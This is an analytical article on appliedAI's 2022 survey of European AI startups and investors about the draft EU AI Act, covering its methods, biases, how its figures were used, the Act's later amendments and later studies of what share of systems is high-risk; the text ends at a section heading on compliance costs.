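# The appliedAI AI Act Impact Survey of 2022: what European AI startups and investors expected from the AI Act

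## The draft AI Act in late 2022 and how the survey was done

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) is a questionnaire study of what European AI companies and investors expected from the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence. appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published it on 12 December 2022, when the law was still a draft. Answers came from 113 startups and other AI developers and from 15 venture capital firms. According to appliedAI, 33–50% of the companies' AI systems would count as high-risk, against the 5–15% that the European Commission had assumed. Half the startups expected the law to slow AI innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. How much weight these figures can bear depends on what the draft required, what appliedAI told respondents about it, and how it found them.

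### The draft law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies in every member state. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, then had to agree on a final text. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere, and its requirements depend mainly on the system's purpose. The draft divided AI systems into four classes.

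| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Social scoring; harmful subliminal manipulation; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk (Article 6) | Software that filters job applications; AI in many medical devices | The provider must meet strict requirements before sale |
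| Information duty (Article 52) | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its products |
| Low or minimal risk | Most other systems | No specific duties |

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that ministers adopted that December, used two annexes to define which AI systems were high-risk. Annex II listed existing EU product-safety laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if it was a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law already required an outside body to check it before sale. One startup that appliedAI interviewed was developing software to predict dangerous rises in brain pressure in intensive-care patients. This software would be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs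 an outside check. AI in cars, aircraft and trains, which a separate part of Annex II covered, was also high-risk, but the Act's requirements would apply to it only indirectly, through later changes to the laws on those vehicles.

Annex III listed uses rather than products, grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. It covered only the uses named within each area. Under employment, for example, the Council named software that evaluates candidates or monitors workers' performance, so a tool that books meeting rooms for a personnel department would not be covered. A named use was not classed as high-risk if the system's output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission was to specify what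 "purely accessory" meant within a year of the law's entry into force.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider of a high-risk system had to manage the system's risks throughout its life and train it on relevant, representative data. The provider also had to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity.

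The company also needed a quality management system, meaning written procedures for areas ranging from design control to incident reporting, in proportion to its size. It had to keep its documentation for ten years, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Before sale, it had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the requirements, and then affix the CE mark. Providers of most Annex III systems could do this check themselves. An outside body had to do it for Annex II products, and for biometric identification where the provider had not fully applied recognised technical standards. An outside assessment adds fees and waiting time, which matter for a small company.

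General-purpose AI was a late addition to the draft. The Council defined it as any system that could be used in many contexts and that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as image recognition, translation or pattern detection. This definition covered far more than large language models, and even a four-person company selling an image-recognition component could qualify. If such a system might be used in a high-risk application, its provider would have to meet an adapted form of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would set out later. Providers who excluded all high-risk uses in good faith were exempt.

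The draft Act also exempted small and medium-sized enterprises from the duties for general-purpose AI. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, did not need a quality management system. Both exemptions applied only to firms without partner or linked enterprises.

### Which text the respondents judged

The survey ran while the Council was revising the draft AI Act. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, circulated its fourth compromise text on 19 October, within days of the survey's start. That text was an earlier version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November, ministers adopted it on 6 December, and appliedAI published its survey results six days later.

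appliedAI's managing director referred to the fourth compromise text when commenting on those results, but the questionnaire does not fully match that text. The questionnaire defines AI partly by "a certain level of autonomy", a phrase that the Council replaced with "elements" of autonomy in the fourth compromise text. It also gives predictive policing as an example of a prohibited practice, although the Council's list of prohibitions did not include it and the December version classed it as high-risk. Respondents were therefore judging a summary of a draft that was still changing, though the questionnaire linked to the annexes.

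The Council's adoption of its text on 6 December did little to make the survey answers outdated. The Council had softened the high-risk rules in the Commission's 2021 proposal. It had introduced the exception for purely accessory output, removed three uses from Annex III (police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checks on travel documents) and added two (critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance). But the exception and the insurance entry were already in the October text. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, called the Council's version broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. BusinessEurope, a federation of European business associations, objected that the high-risk categories were still too broad, and that leaving the details to later legislation would give investors no certainty in the short term.

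Parliament had not yet taken a position. Its members were debating more than 3,000 amendments, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The length of the transition period between entry into force and application was also unsettled, with the Commission proposing 24 months and the Council 36. Startups and investors were therefore predicting how they would react to duties that were at least two years away and could still change.

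### Who made the survey

appliedAI Initiative GmbH, a company, initiated and published the survey. Credit often goes instead to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit sister organisation, and the confusion is easy to understand. Andreas Liebl, one of the report's two authors, was managing director of both, and the Institute presents appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* on its own website. The other author, Till Klein, led appliedAI's work on trustworthy AI and had earlier worked on the regulation of medical devices and drones and as an auditor of quality management systems.

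Six national AI organisations distributed the questionnaire: AI Austria, Hub France IA, Germany's KI-Bundesverband, AI Poland, AI Sweden and the Dutch NL AI Coalitie. The KI-Bundesverband is an association of more than 400 AI companies, AI Sweden is a national centre with government support, and the NL AI Coalitie is a public-private partnership. Three startup centres also took part: UnternehmerTUM in Munich, which Liebl had once helped to run, Agoranov in Paris and DTU Skylab in Denmark.

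In the foreword, the partners named competitiveness, trustworthiness and speed as their common targets and complained of a "strong imbalance" in a debate that dwelt on AI's risks. Their first recommendation was to keep European competitiveness at the centre of the discussion. The Polish partner, Digital Poland Foundation, went further by titling its announcement *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem*, which presents the respondents' expectation as a plain forecast. This doesn't make the answers false, but organisations with a stake in lighter rules chose whom to invite, wrote the questions and interpreted the replies. The two questionnaires, which appliedAI printed in full, therefore deserve a close reading.

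### The questionnaires

Startups answered the survey between mid-October and mid-November 2022. They first described their product as a solution for one industry, a solution for one business function, a general technology service, or a tool for AI development. They then said whether they had heard of the AI Act and whether they were developing AI as the form defined it. Next, they placed their "flag-ship" use case in one of the four risk classes or ticked "not sure". Those who ticked "not sure" could explain what was unclear.

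Respondents then rated seven requirements for high-risk systems and eight obligations of their providers on a five-point scale from very difficult to very easy. The printed form shows no branching, so a company with a low-risk product apparently rated the same fifteen items as a maker of medical devices.

The startups chose the impact they expected on their own company only after working through a form that dealt largely with duties that would never apply to many of them. The options ranged from a positive impact to a slowdown, an end to AI development, or moving AI activities outside the EU. This order probably made the answers more negative, but measuring the effect would require a second group that answered in a different order.

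The next question was about the cost of compliance. The form quoted the Commission's estimates for a company of 50 people with one high-risk product: €193,000 to €330,050 if it had to set up a quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one. Respondents then wrote in their own estimate. The remaining questions covered who would gain in global competition, whether the company's system was general-purpose, what support the company wanted, and what it expected from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI with guidance from the authorities. At the end, respondents could name one thing they would change in the Act.

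Neither questionnaire mentions the exemptions for small firms, although the Council's October text would already have exempted microenterprises from the quality management system requirement. The printed startup form also has no question about headcount, turnover or the age of the company, so readers cannot work out how many of the 113 startups would have qualified for an exemption or compare the group with European AI startups in general.

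The 15 investors received a different form. They could state how much they planned to invest in 2023, then judged how competitive European AI startups were, gave the share of their portfolio that used AI, and stated whether they had heard of the Act. A briefing then listed the Act's expected costs and benefits. The startups' form had not set out the benefits, which included higher quality and more trust among users. The investors then predicted how the Act would affect the competitiveness of European startups, the kinds of AI that would attract money, and their own investments. They rated how a high-risk or low-risk label would change a startup's valuation and four other measures of its appeal, and finished with advice to policymakers and startups.

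Before giving their views, investors read in the briefing that about 38% of the startups surveyed would be high-risk and that another 17% or so potentially would be. The total, 55%, is higher than the 33–50% that appliedAI eventually published. Because the investors had just read some of the startups' answers, their pessimism is not independent evidence for the startups' pessimism. At least one investor cited the startup results in his advice to policymakers as proof that the draft had missed its aim.

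The dates of the investor survey are uncertain. According to the report, it ran from early November to early December. According to the slide version of appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which has the same date as the report, it ended in mid-November. With only 15 respondents, a few late replies could have shifted the percentages, but nothing published shows whether any arrived.

### The sample

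The startup respondents came from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, six of the EU's 27 member states. Almost all (96%) were providers of systems that met the draft's definition of AI, so the survey reached companies that the law would affect. The investors had between about a tenth and all of their portfolios in AI, and the median fund planned to invest €10–50 million.

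appliedAI reported that 65% of the startups had familiarised themselves with the Act beforehand, with the Netherlands (89%) and Germany (80%) in the lead and Poland last. Among investors the figure was 60%, and only "on a superficial level". Even these numbers may flatter the respondents. The printed question was whether they had *heard* of the Act, which is a much lower bar. If the printed form is the one they saw, about a third of the startups met the law for the first time in the questionnaire, and a few minutes later predicted what it would do to their business.

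appliedAI did not draw the sample at random. The partner organisations passed the questionnaire on through their networks, and companies decided for themselves whether to answer. Nor did appliedAI publish a response rate, so there is no telling whether the 113 were most of those invited or a small minority. For scale, it cited two rough counts of the field: about 500 AI startups in France, Germany and Sweden in 2020, and 1,600 across Europe, including the UK, in 2019. Set against the larger count, 113 is about 7%. But the two groups do not match, because the 113 include AI developers that are not startups, and the 1,600 include British companies that the survey left out.

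A standard margin of error does not apply to these results, because the companies selected themselves and their reasons for answering may well be connected with their opinion of the Act. For a percentage from a random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. With p at 50%, the margin would be about 9 percentage points for 113 startups and 25 for 15 investors. The formula measures only random sampling error, and it holds only if chance decided who was in the sample and every company had a known probability of selection.

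Suppose that 30% of all AI startups expected the Act to slow them down, and that these startups were twice as likely as the others to fill in the survey. About 46% of respondents would then expect a slowdown (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7)). Ten times as many respondents would shrink the calculated margin of error to about 3 points, but the result would still be 16 points too high.

The real sample seems more likely to include too many high-risk companies than too few, because a company that expects to be classed as high-risk has more reason to fill in the form than one whose product the Act barely affects. But companies with links to a national AI organisation may also be better informed than others, and perhaps less easily alarmed, so the overall direction of the bias is a matter of judgement.

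appliedAI acknowledged that it had reached only a share of Europe's AI startups. It also acknowledged that it had not controlled for how well respondents knew the Act: the form offered guidance on the risk classes, but whether people understood it is unknown. Random selection would not have cured that. A perfectly drawn sample of founders can still put their own products in the wrong class.

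## The case built on the survey and the case against it

### The critics' argument

appliedAI and its partners used the survey to argue that the draft AI Act would hold back European startups and help their foreign competitors. The argument begins with the share of systems that count as high-risk. If it is well above the Commission's 5–15%, as appliedAI concluded from the answers, the law will cost the industry more than lawmakers supposed when they weighed its benefits against its burdens. General-purpose AI adds to the difference, because the Commission had made no estimate for this late addition to the draft, and about 45% of the startups considered their system general-purpose. In appliedAI's view, the drafters had written these duties with the large models of big technology companies in mind.

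The burden would also fall more heavily on startups than on large manufacturers. A large manufacturer often already has a quality management system and staff who handle conformity assessments, because other EU product laws require them, while a startup with one unfinished product has neither. The respondents rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements, and found record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation more manageable. One French startup wrote that it could not say what compliance would cost because it had four people and nobody responsible for quality.

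The startup behind the brain-pressure software, which also makes AI for the creative arts, told appliedAI that it was seriously considering giving up its high-risk medical work. Hospitals' legal departments did not know what the Act would mean for them and would rather do nothing than make a mistake. Explaining the rules to them would take time away from development. But some of the company's complaints in the interview were about older laws. The fees and waiting times that worried it came from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and data protection rules had already ended its project to predict hospitals' demand for blood.

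Lawmakers had tried to spare the smallest firms by exempting them from the quality management system. appliedAI objected that startups want to grow, so they must plan for compliance from the beginning or redo the work when they outgrow the exemption. The German AI Association (KI-Bundesverband), which had helped to distribute the survey, repeats this objection in *Towards the finish line* (2023), its position paper for the final negotiations on the Act, and concludes that the exemption would not work in practice. That conclusion goes too far. In the same paper, Tina Klüwer of K.I.E.Z., a startup centre, reported that German AI startups were on average three years old and had three employees, well below the exemption's limit of ten. Companies that small benefit from putting off an expense for several years, and many startups fail before they would ever have to pay. A stronger objection is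 that the exemption was narrow, since small firms still had to handle risk management, data governance and the conformity assessment.

Of the investors surveyed, 73% expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. Björn Hovstadius of AI Sweden argued in the report that even low-risk startups would suffer, because the mere possibility of being labelled high-risk or general-purpose creates uncertainty, which investors hate. Startups would then face both compliance costs and a shortage of money. According to the report's foreword, the region drew only 6% of the world's investment in AI startups, against 53% for the United States.

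The last step is that foreign companies gain, as respondents expected the main winners to be large American technology companies and startups outside the EU. Foreign companies must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, but large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A startup in California can also grow at home and enter the EU once it can afford to comply, while a startup in Munich usually has to comply to serve its first customers. The German AI Association added that large companies would even ask for more regulation, because it keeps newcomers out.

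Almost the opposite complaint comes from the United States. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argued that American firms bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the AI models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use, and because the maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover. Both complaints can be partly true, since American firms may pay most of the total cost while a small European firm pays more in proportion to its revenue. Neither appliedAI nor Nagrath measured whether American or European firms lose customers as a result.

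### What appliedAI recommended

appliedAI did not ask lawmakers to drop the Act. It argued that if Europe went ahead, startups would need substantial support at the same time. The report ends with six recommendations:

1. Keep European competitiveness at the centre of the discussion.
2. Narrow the high-risk criteria, so that the share of affected systems comes closer to the expected 5–15%.
3. Take account of startups that provide general-purpose AI when setting the duties for it.
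4. Foresee bottlenecks, for example in outside conformity assessments, and remove them.
5. Design regulatory sandboxes that encourage innovation in a protected but attractive setting.
6. Update the Coordinated Plan, the joint AI strategy of the Commission and the member states, to meet startups' needs, and reduce the cost of compliance.

Narrowing the high-risk criteria would change the most for companies, but appliedAI's reason for it is weak. The 5–15% figure was a forecast, and appliedAI treated it as a target. A use belongs on the list if it can seriously harm people, however many companies offer it. A higher count than expected justifies redoing the cost estimate, but taking a use off the list requires an argument about that use. The German AI Association offered such arguments in 2023, when it objected to treating whole areas such as education and employment as high-risk. It cited Retorio,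 whose video training for employees might count as high-risk even when it taught them to follow compliance rules.

### The defence of the Act

Defenders of the Act expect it to increase sales by making buyers trust AI products. Buyers can rarely check whether an AI system is accurate or fair, so a cautious hospital or bank may buy nothing. A CE mark gives them a reason to buy and helps careful developers stand out. Herman Kienhuis, managing partner of the AI-focused venture fund Curiosity, made this case in Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023), an article about the survey's results. He said compliance could be a selling point in high-risk applications, so his fund was not avoiding them. He also thought that rules for fair and safe AI led to better product design and wider adoption, and that the Act might set an international standard that would help European startups compete abroad.

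appliedAI's own interview makes this more plausible. The hospitals' lawyers hesitated because they did not know what the law would require of them, and an established set of rules might reassure them. It could do so only once the technical standards and the authorities were in place, though.

Some of the surveyed startups agreed with Kienhuis, who is only one investor and has an interest in speaking well of the companies he funds. About 16% expected a positive impact, which the form defined as embracing the obligations and believing that they added value. These startups answered without the list of benefits that the investors received. Till Klein of appliedAI told Science|Business that some hoped to profit from making their product particularly explainable. appliedAI reported these positive responses in the body of the report but left them out of the executive summary, which did include the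 16% who were considering stopping or leaving.

The Act's design has academic defenders too. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that the law limits unnecessary burdens in several ways. Most AI uses are low-risk and carry few duties. Providers of high-risk systems have to reduce risks only as far as is reasonable, until the remaining risk is acceptable. If they follow technical standards that industry helps to write, the authorities presume that they comply, but they can also show compliance another way. Meyers also thought that other factors explained much more of Europe's weak growth than regulation did.

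This is a better answer to the complaint that the duties are unmanageable than to the complaint that they reach too many companies. Meyers expected high-risk uses to be a small minority but gave no figure, and appliedAI disputes this expectation. He also shared some of the critics' worries. He called the risk categories crude. He supported Hovstadius's point about uncertainty by warning that the Commission could add a use to the high-risk list after investors had paid for a product on the assumption that it was not high-risk.

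Many companies support the Act's aims but dislike its details. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society organisations in autumn 2025. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said the Act's clear definitions gave these firms legal certainty and gave consumers trust. Empion, whose AI is used in recruitment and personnel work, called the requirements feasible and regarded documentation as part of good engineering. A civil society organisation argued that the Act also steers innovation, since founders can learn from its prohibitions which products Europe does not want.

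These findings came from people who would not be expected to favour the Act. The German AI Association supported the study, and Hacker and Kilian co-wrote the association's 2023 position paper. But interviewees also described investor scepticism, companies avoiding high-risk products and heavier burdens on small firms. Hacker and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study cannot show how common any of these views is.

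A more basic objection to judging the Act by a survey of companies is that it leaves out the people the law is meant to protect. The survey did not ask job applicants whom software might reject, or patients whose treatment might depend on it. Even if every startup had predicted its own reaction correctly, the survey would have measured only the Act's burden on developers. The civil society organisations that Hacker and colleagues interviewed cared most about fundamental rights and democratic oversight. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital-rights organisation, called the Act a democratic achievement because it lets society counter the power of technology. These benefits are hard to quantify, and the Act's defenders have not done so.

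### How the figures travelled

The survey's partners spread its results first. The German AI Association reprinted the executive summary word for word, while the Digital Poland Foundation and UnternehmerTUM wrote their own versions. The news site ActuIA covered the survey, and the lobby group Allied for Startups summarised it in *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*. Professional firms used it to inform clients. Whittaker wrote about it for the law firm Burges Salmon in *EU AI Act*, and Deloitte's *Key developments proposed for the EU AI Act* cites it in an overview of the Council's text.

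| User | Kept | Changed, added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Poland Foundation | The main percentages | Wrote of an "additional" 16% stopping or leaving, then gave a plain 16% further down |
| UnternehmerTUM | 33–50% high-risk, 50% slowdown, 16% stopping or leaving | Made the slowdown "significant"; dropped the recommendations on general-purpose AI and bottlenecks |
| ActuIA | 33% high-risk and 15% unsure; 51% slowdown; 16% expecting a benefit | Gave 12% for stopping or leaving, and seven funds instead of 15 |
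| Allied for Startups | The main percentages and all six recommendations | Added that the Act applies wherever a company is based; predicted a halt to job creation |
| Whittaker | 50% slowdown, 16% stopping or leaving, all six recommendations | Shortened 33–50% to "33%+"; added that the Act also covers companies outside the EU |
| Deloitte | 33% high-risk, 45% general-purpose | Credited the German AI Association; dropped the slowdown and relocation |

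Some of these differences go back to appliedAI. The summary of its report gives 16% for stopping or leaving, but the body gives about 12%, so ActuIA's lower figure is not a mistake. ActuIA's count of seven funds probably is, because its percentages for investors' plans fit the 19 answers in the final report. The Polish description of the 16% as "additional" matches appliedAI's own heading that two thirds of startups expected a negative effect. But companies could tick more than one box, and 113 of them gave 142 answers, so the same company could expect to slow down and also consider leaving.

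appliedAI's wording varied as well. The report says that 73% of investors expected the Act to "reduce or significantly reduce" competitiveness, which puts mild and severe pessimists together. In the summary on appliedAI's slides, most investors expected it to "drastically reduce" competitiveness.

Allied for Startups made the most serious change. It presented Hovstadius's opinion about uncertainty as a survey finding and concluded that investment would drop and AI startups would stop creating jobs, although neither questionnaire had a question about jobs. Of the six users in the table, only ActuIA mentioned the startups that expected to benefit, and none mentioned that the respondents had selected themselves. Science|Business did better by separating the 33% who were sure their systems were high-risk from the 15% who were unsure, calling the sample modest, and interviewing an investor who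 disagreed.

The survey was also used in lobbying. ActuIA reported that the data had gone to members of the European Parliament, but did not say what the members did with the data. The German AI Association's 2023 position paper cited the survey to support its claim that the number of high-risk systems was likely to be "significantly higher than intended by the legislator". The paper gave none of the survey's figures, and readers had to check the reference to learn that the evidence was a questionnaire from the association and its partners.

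Later critics made similar arguments with other evidence. In 2025 more than 30 founders and investors signed an open letter, drafted by Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, asking member states to pause the Act. They objected that guidance was unfinished and that national authorities might interpret the rules differently. FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* describes the letter but does not mention appliedAI's survey. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* covers a different survey, from October 2025, in which a third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulatory requirements, while 60% said they had not. These answers are better evidence than predictions because they report what companies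 had done, but they do not show what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost, because those duties did not yet apply.

### What became law

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026. Several changes resemble appliedAI's recommendations, but this does not show that the survey caused them. The Council had written its exception for purely accessory output before appliedAI published anything, and BusinessEurope also wanted narrower high-risk categories.

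Article 6(3) of the final Act replaced the Council's exception with a longer one. A system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or only prepares an assessment. The provider decides whether the exception applies and must document that decision. Systems that profile people can never qualify, which probably rules out much recruitment software. The exception also does not apply to medical devices and other regulated products. Deloitte had warned that even the Council's simpler version would make classification harder, because companies would have to look at how staff actually relied on a system's output.

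The Omnibus does more for regulated products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release of 29 June 2026 also describes a way to limit the Act's application where laws on medical devices, toys or lifts already contain similar AI requirements. The German AI Association had complained of such overlaps in 2023, citing a sensor for helping robots detect people that had to satisfy both the machinery rules and the AI Act.

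The rules on general-purpose AI changed more than any other part of the Act. ChatGPT was released between the survey and the publication of its results, and Meyers thinks it was a large part of why lawmakers insisted on separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must document them, summarise their training data, respect EU copyright law and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have stricter duties. Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably crossed this threshold, only one of them European. A small company no longer takes on such duties merely because its product recognises images, so the survey's 45% figure does not show how many startups have them today. The rules remain somewhat unclear for startups that fine-tune another company's model, and Hacker and colleagues asked for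 clearer ones.

The final Act went further on sandboxes than the Council's draft, which had let member states decide whether to set one up. The Act required each member state to have at least one by August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the deadline to August 2027. Even a working sandbox may not give startups what they want. One respondent pointed out that an AI product needs paying customers, who are not in the sandbox. The German AI Association expected investors to hold back until it was clear whether a product could be sold outside the sandbox.

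TechRound's *Experts Comment* lists reduced fees and simplified procedures among the final Act's concessions to small firms. But lawmakers dropped the Council's full exemption for microenterprises from the quality management system requirement, and only allowed them to meet parts of it in a simplified way. The Omnibus then extended several forms of support to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). The EU's stated reason, that companies crossing the threshold suddenly face the rules for large enterprises, is close to appliedAI's argument about growth. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Omnibus also simplifies documentation for both SMEs and small mid-caps.

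The largest concession is a delay, which appliedAI had not asked for. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The amendments also add a restriction on industry by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the risk-based approach as unchanged and the new deadlines as the main difference.

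Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Critics of the Act had been right about the standards. Andreas Liebl of appliedAI had complained in the 2022 report that startups already had to design for the Act without any standards or tools, and the German AI Association doubted in 2023 that the standards would be ready within two years. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, partly blamed industry. He told Hacker and colleagues that it was somewhat hypocritical of economic actors to cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the whole debate.

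## How many systems are high-risk, and what compliance costs

### The startups' own answers

appliedAI's range of 33–50% comes from one question, in which each of the 113 companies chose a risk class for its main product. About 33% chose high-risk, and according to ActuIA another 15% were unsure. Together that makes 48%, which appliedAI apparently rounded up to 50%. The top of the range is therefore correct only if every unsure company has a high-risk product. The 33% isn't a firm minimum either, because some of the companies that chose high-risk may have been wrong.

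Startups are likely to misclassify some of their systems. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, argue that classifying a system under the Act takes legal, technical and domain expertise, which few small startups have in-house. Even specialists disagree about how to classify systems. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had two computer scientists and a lawyer separately classify 514 German AI projects. All three chose the same class for 61% of the projects. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched for 26%. The computer scientists struggled with references to other laws, and the lawyer with the technology. The startups in the appliedAI survey had the advantage of knowing their own products, whereas the researchers had only short descriptions of the projects.

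appliedAI set its result against the Commission's 5–15% and concluded that a central assumption of the Commission "does not hold". But the two figures measure different things. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission calculated that applying the requirements to all AI would cost about €3 billion in 2025. It then needed a share to scale this down. Since the high-risk class was meant for exceptional circumstances, it assumed that 5–15% of all applications would be affected, which gave €100–500 million. Lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission admitted that it could not estimate the costs precisely. It had not counted any applications.

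"All applications" includes the many systems companies use internally, for example to forecast demand or sort invoices, while appliedAI counted one product per startup. Suppose a market has 500 AI applications, 100 of them startups' main products. If 33 of those 100 and 20 of the other 400 are high-risk, the share is 33% among the startups' products and about 11% overall, so both appliedAI and the Commission would be right.

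The finding that 45% called their system general-purpose calls for the same caution, because it too depends on how companies saw their main product. The form probably raised the figure by defining general-purpose AI as a system "able to perform" generally applicable functions. The Council's definition, as Hauer and colleagues describe it, depended instead on what the provider intended. For example, software that finds tumours in scans is able to recognise images, even though nobody sells it as a general image-recognition tool.

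Some of these startups would have had no duties because of the draft's exemptions. The 45% and the 33% can't be added together, because the same system can count toward both and appliedAI did not publish the overlap.

### Later classifications

Three later studies relied on outside reviewers instead of the companies. Their results vary a lot, mainly because the studies looked at different kinds of systems.

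appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) covers 106 systems for ordinary company functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. appliedAI judged 19 of them (18%) to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not decide on the other 42. If all of these were high-risk, the share would be 58%, but after discussions with the EU institutions appliedAI thought that most of them could turn out to be low-risk.

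Nine of the 19 high-risk systems were for human resources. Excluding that function, the high-risk share falls to 10 of 96, or about 10%, which is in the middle of the Commission's range. appliedAI had collected the systems as illustrations, with 8 to 14 for each function, and left out most AI that is built into products. A collection with more recruitment tools would have had a higher high-risk share.

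Hauer and colleagues found a much higher share of high-risk systems, 160 of 514 projects (31%), using the Commission's 2021 draft. The projects came from an online database in which German companies and researchers describe their own work. Of the 160, 98 were medical devices and 18 were systems for vehicles, ships and aircraft, which the Act would affect only indirectly. Without those 18, the share is 28%.

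This 31% is almost the same as the 33% in appliedAI's survey, yet the two teams drew opposite conclusions. appliedAI was alarmed, while Hauer and colleagues took their result as an indication that nobody needed to fear over-regulation, because 61% of the projects would have no duties at all and most of the high-risk ones were in medicine, which was already heavily regulated. The teams disagree about how much regulation is too much, and a better count wouldn't resolve that.

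*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, is the largest of the three studies and the only one to use the final Act. Starting from its own directory of German AI startups, the institute used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 use cases from the websites and product pages of 628 startups. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified each use case by risk. The most common answer became the provisional label, and ties went to the lower risk class. Two human reviewers checked the labels and discussed any that either of them rejected. The institute then gave each startup the class of its riskiest use case.

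The reviewers could classify 559 of the 628 startups. Of these, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, and 270 were low-risk. The other 69 were unclear, often because classification depended on how customers would use the product. For instance, software that predicts battery faults might or might not perform a safety function. Across all 628 startups, the high-risk share is 22.6% (142/628) if none of the unclear cases is high-risk and 33.6% (211/628) if all of them are.

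The models' majority vote alone would have classed 197 startups (35%) as high-risk. Human reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class and moved none up to high-risk. The models may have labeled too many startups high-risk, but the reviewers started from the models' labels, so they may also have overlooked high-risk systems that the models missed. The 89.6% accuracy that the institute reports for its tool only measures how often the reviewers kept the tool's label.

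The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that would be high-risk, but the institute counted startups, classifying each by its riskiest use case. This raises the figure, because the startups had about four use cases each. The institute did not publish how many of the 2,451 use cases were high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use case, the share would be about 6%. The real share is probably higher, but this minimum is within the Commission's range, so the institute went too far when it concluded that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups".

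The reviewers also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3) for narrow or preparatory tasks, which would take some systems off the high-risk list. The appliedAI Institute for Europe finished its study before the 2026 amendment was final and expected it to change only the deadlines. But the final text also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should lower the high-risk share a little further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* give practical examples that may clarify some of the unclear cases. The Commission put a draft out for consultation until 23 July 2026.

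The table puts the four results on the same footing, with the unclear cases always included in the total.

| Study | What it classified | High-risk if no unclear case is | High-risk if every unclear case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2022 survey | Main products of 113 companies, by the companies themselves | 33% | 48% |
| Hauer and colleagues | 535 German AI projects | 30% | 34% |
| appliedAI, 2023 study | 106 systems for company functions | 18% | 58% |
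| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Riskiest use cases of 628 German startups | 23% | 34% |

Even the lowest of these figures is above 15%, so appliedAI was probably right that startups are affected more often than the Commission's range suggests. The survey's upper figure of 50% looks too high, though. For German startups, between a fifth and a third is more plausible. None of the four studies measured the share of all AI applications, which is what the Commission's cost calculation is based on.

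The 2026 study also suggests that whether a system is high-risk depends little on how general its technology is. Only 14 of the 111 startups working on generative AI (13%) were high-risk, about half the rate for all startups, although 66 had transparency duties.

### What the startups expected to pay
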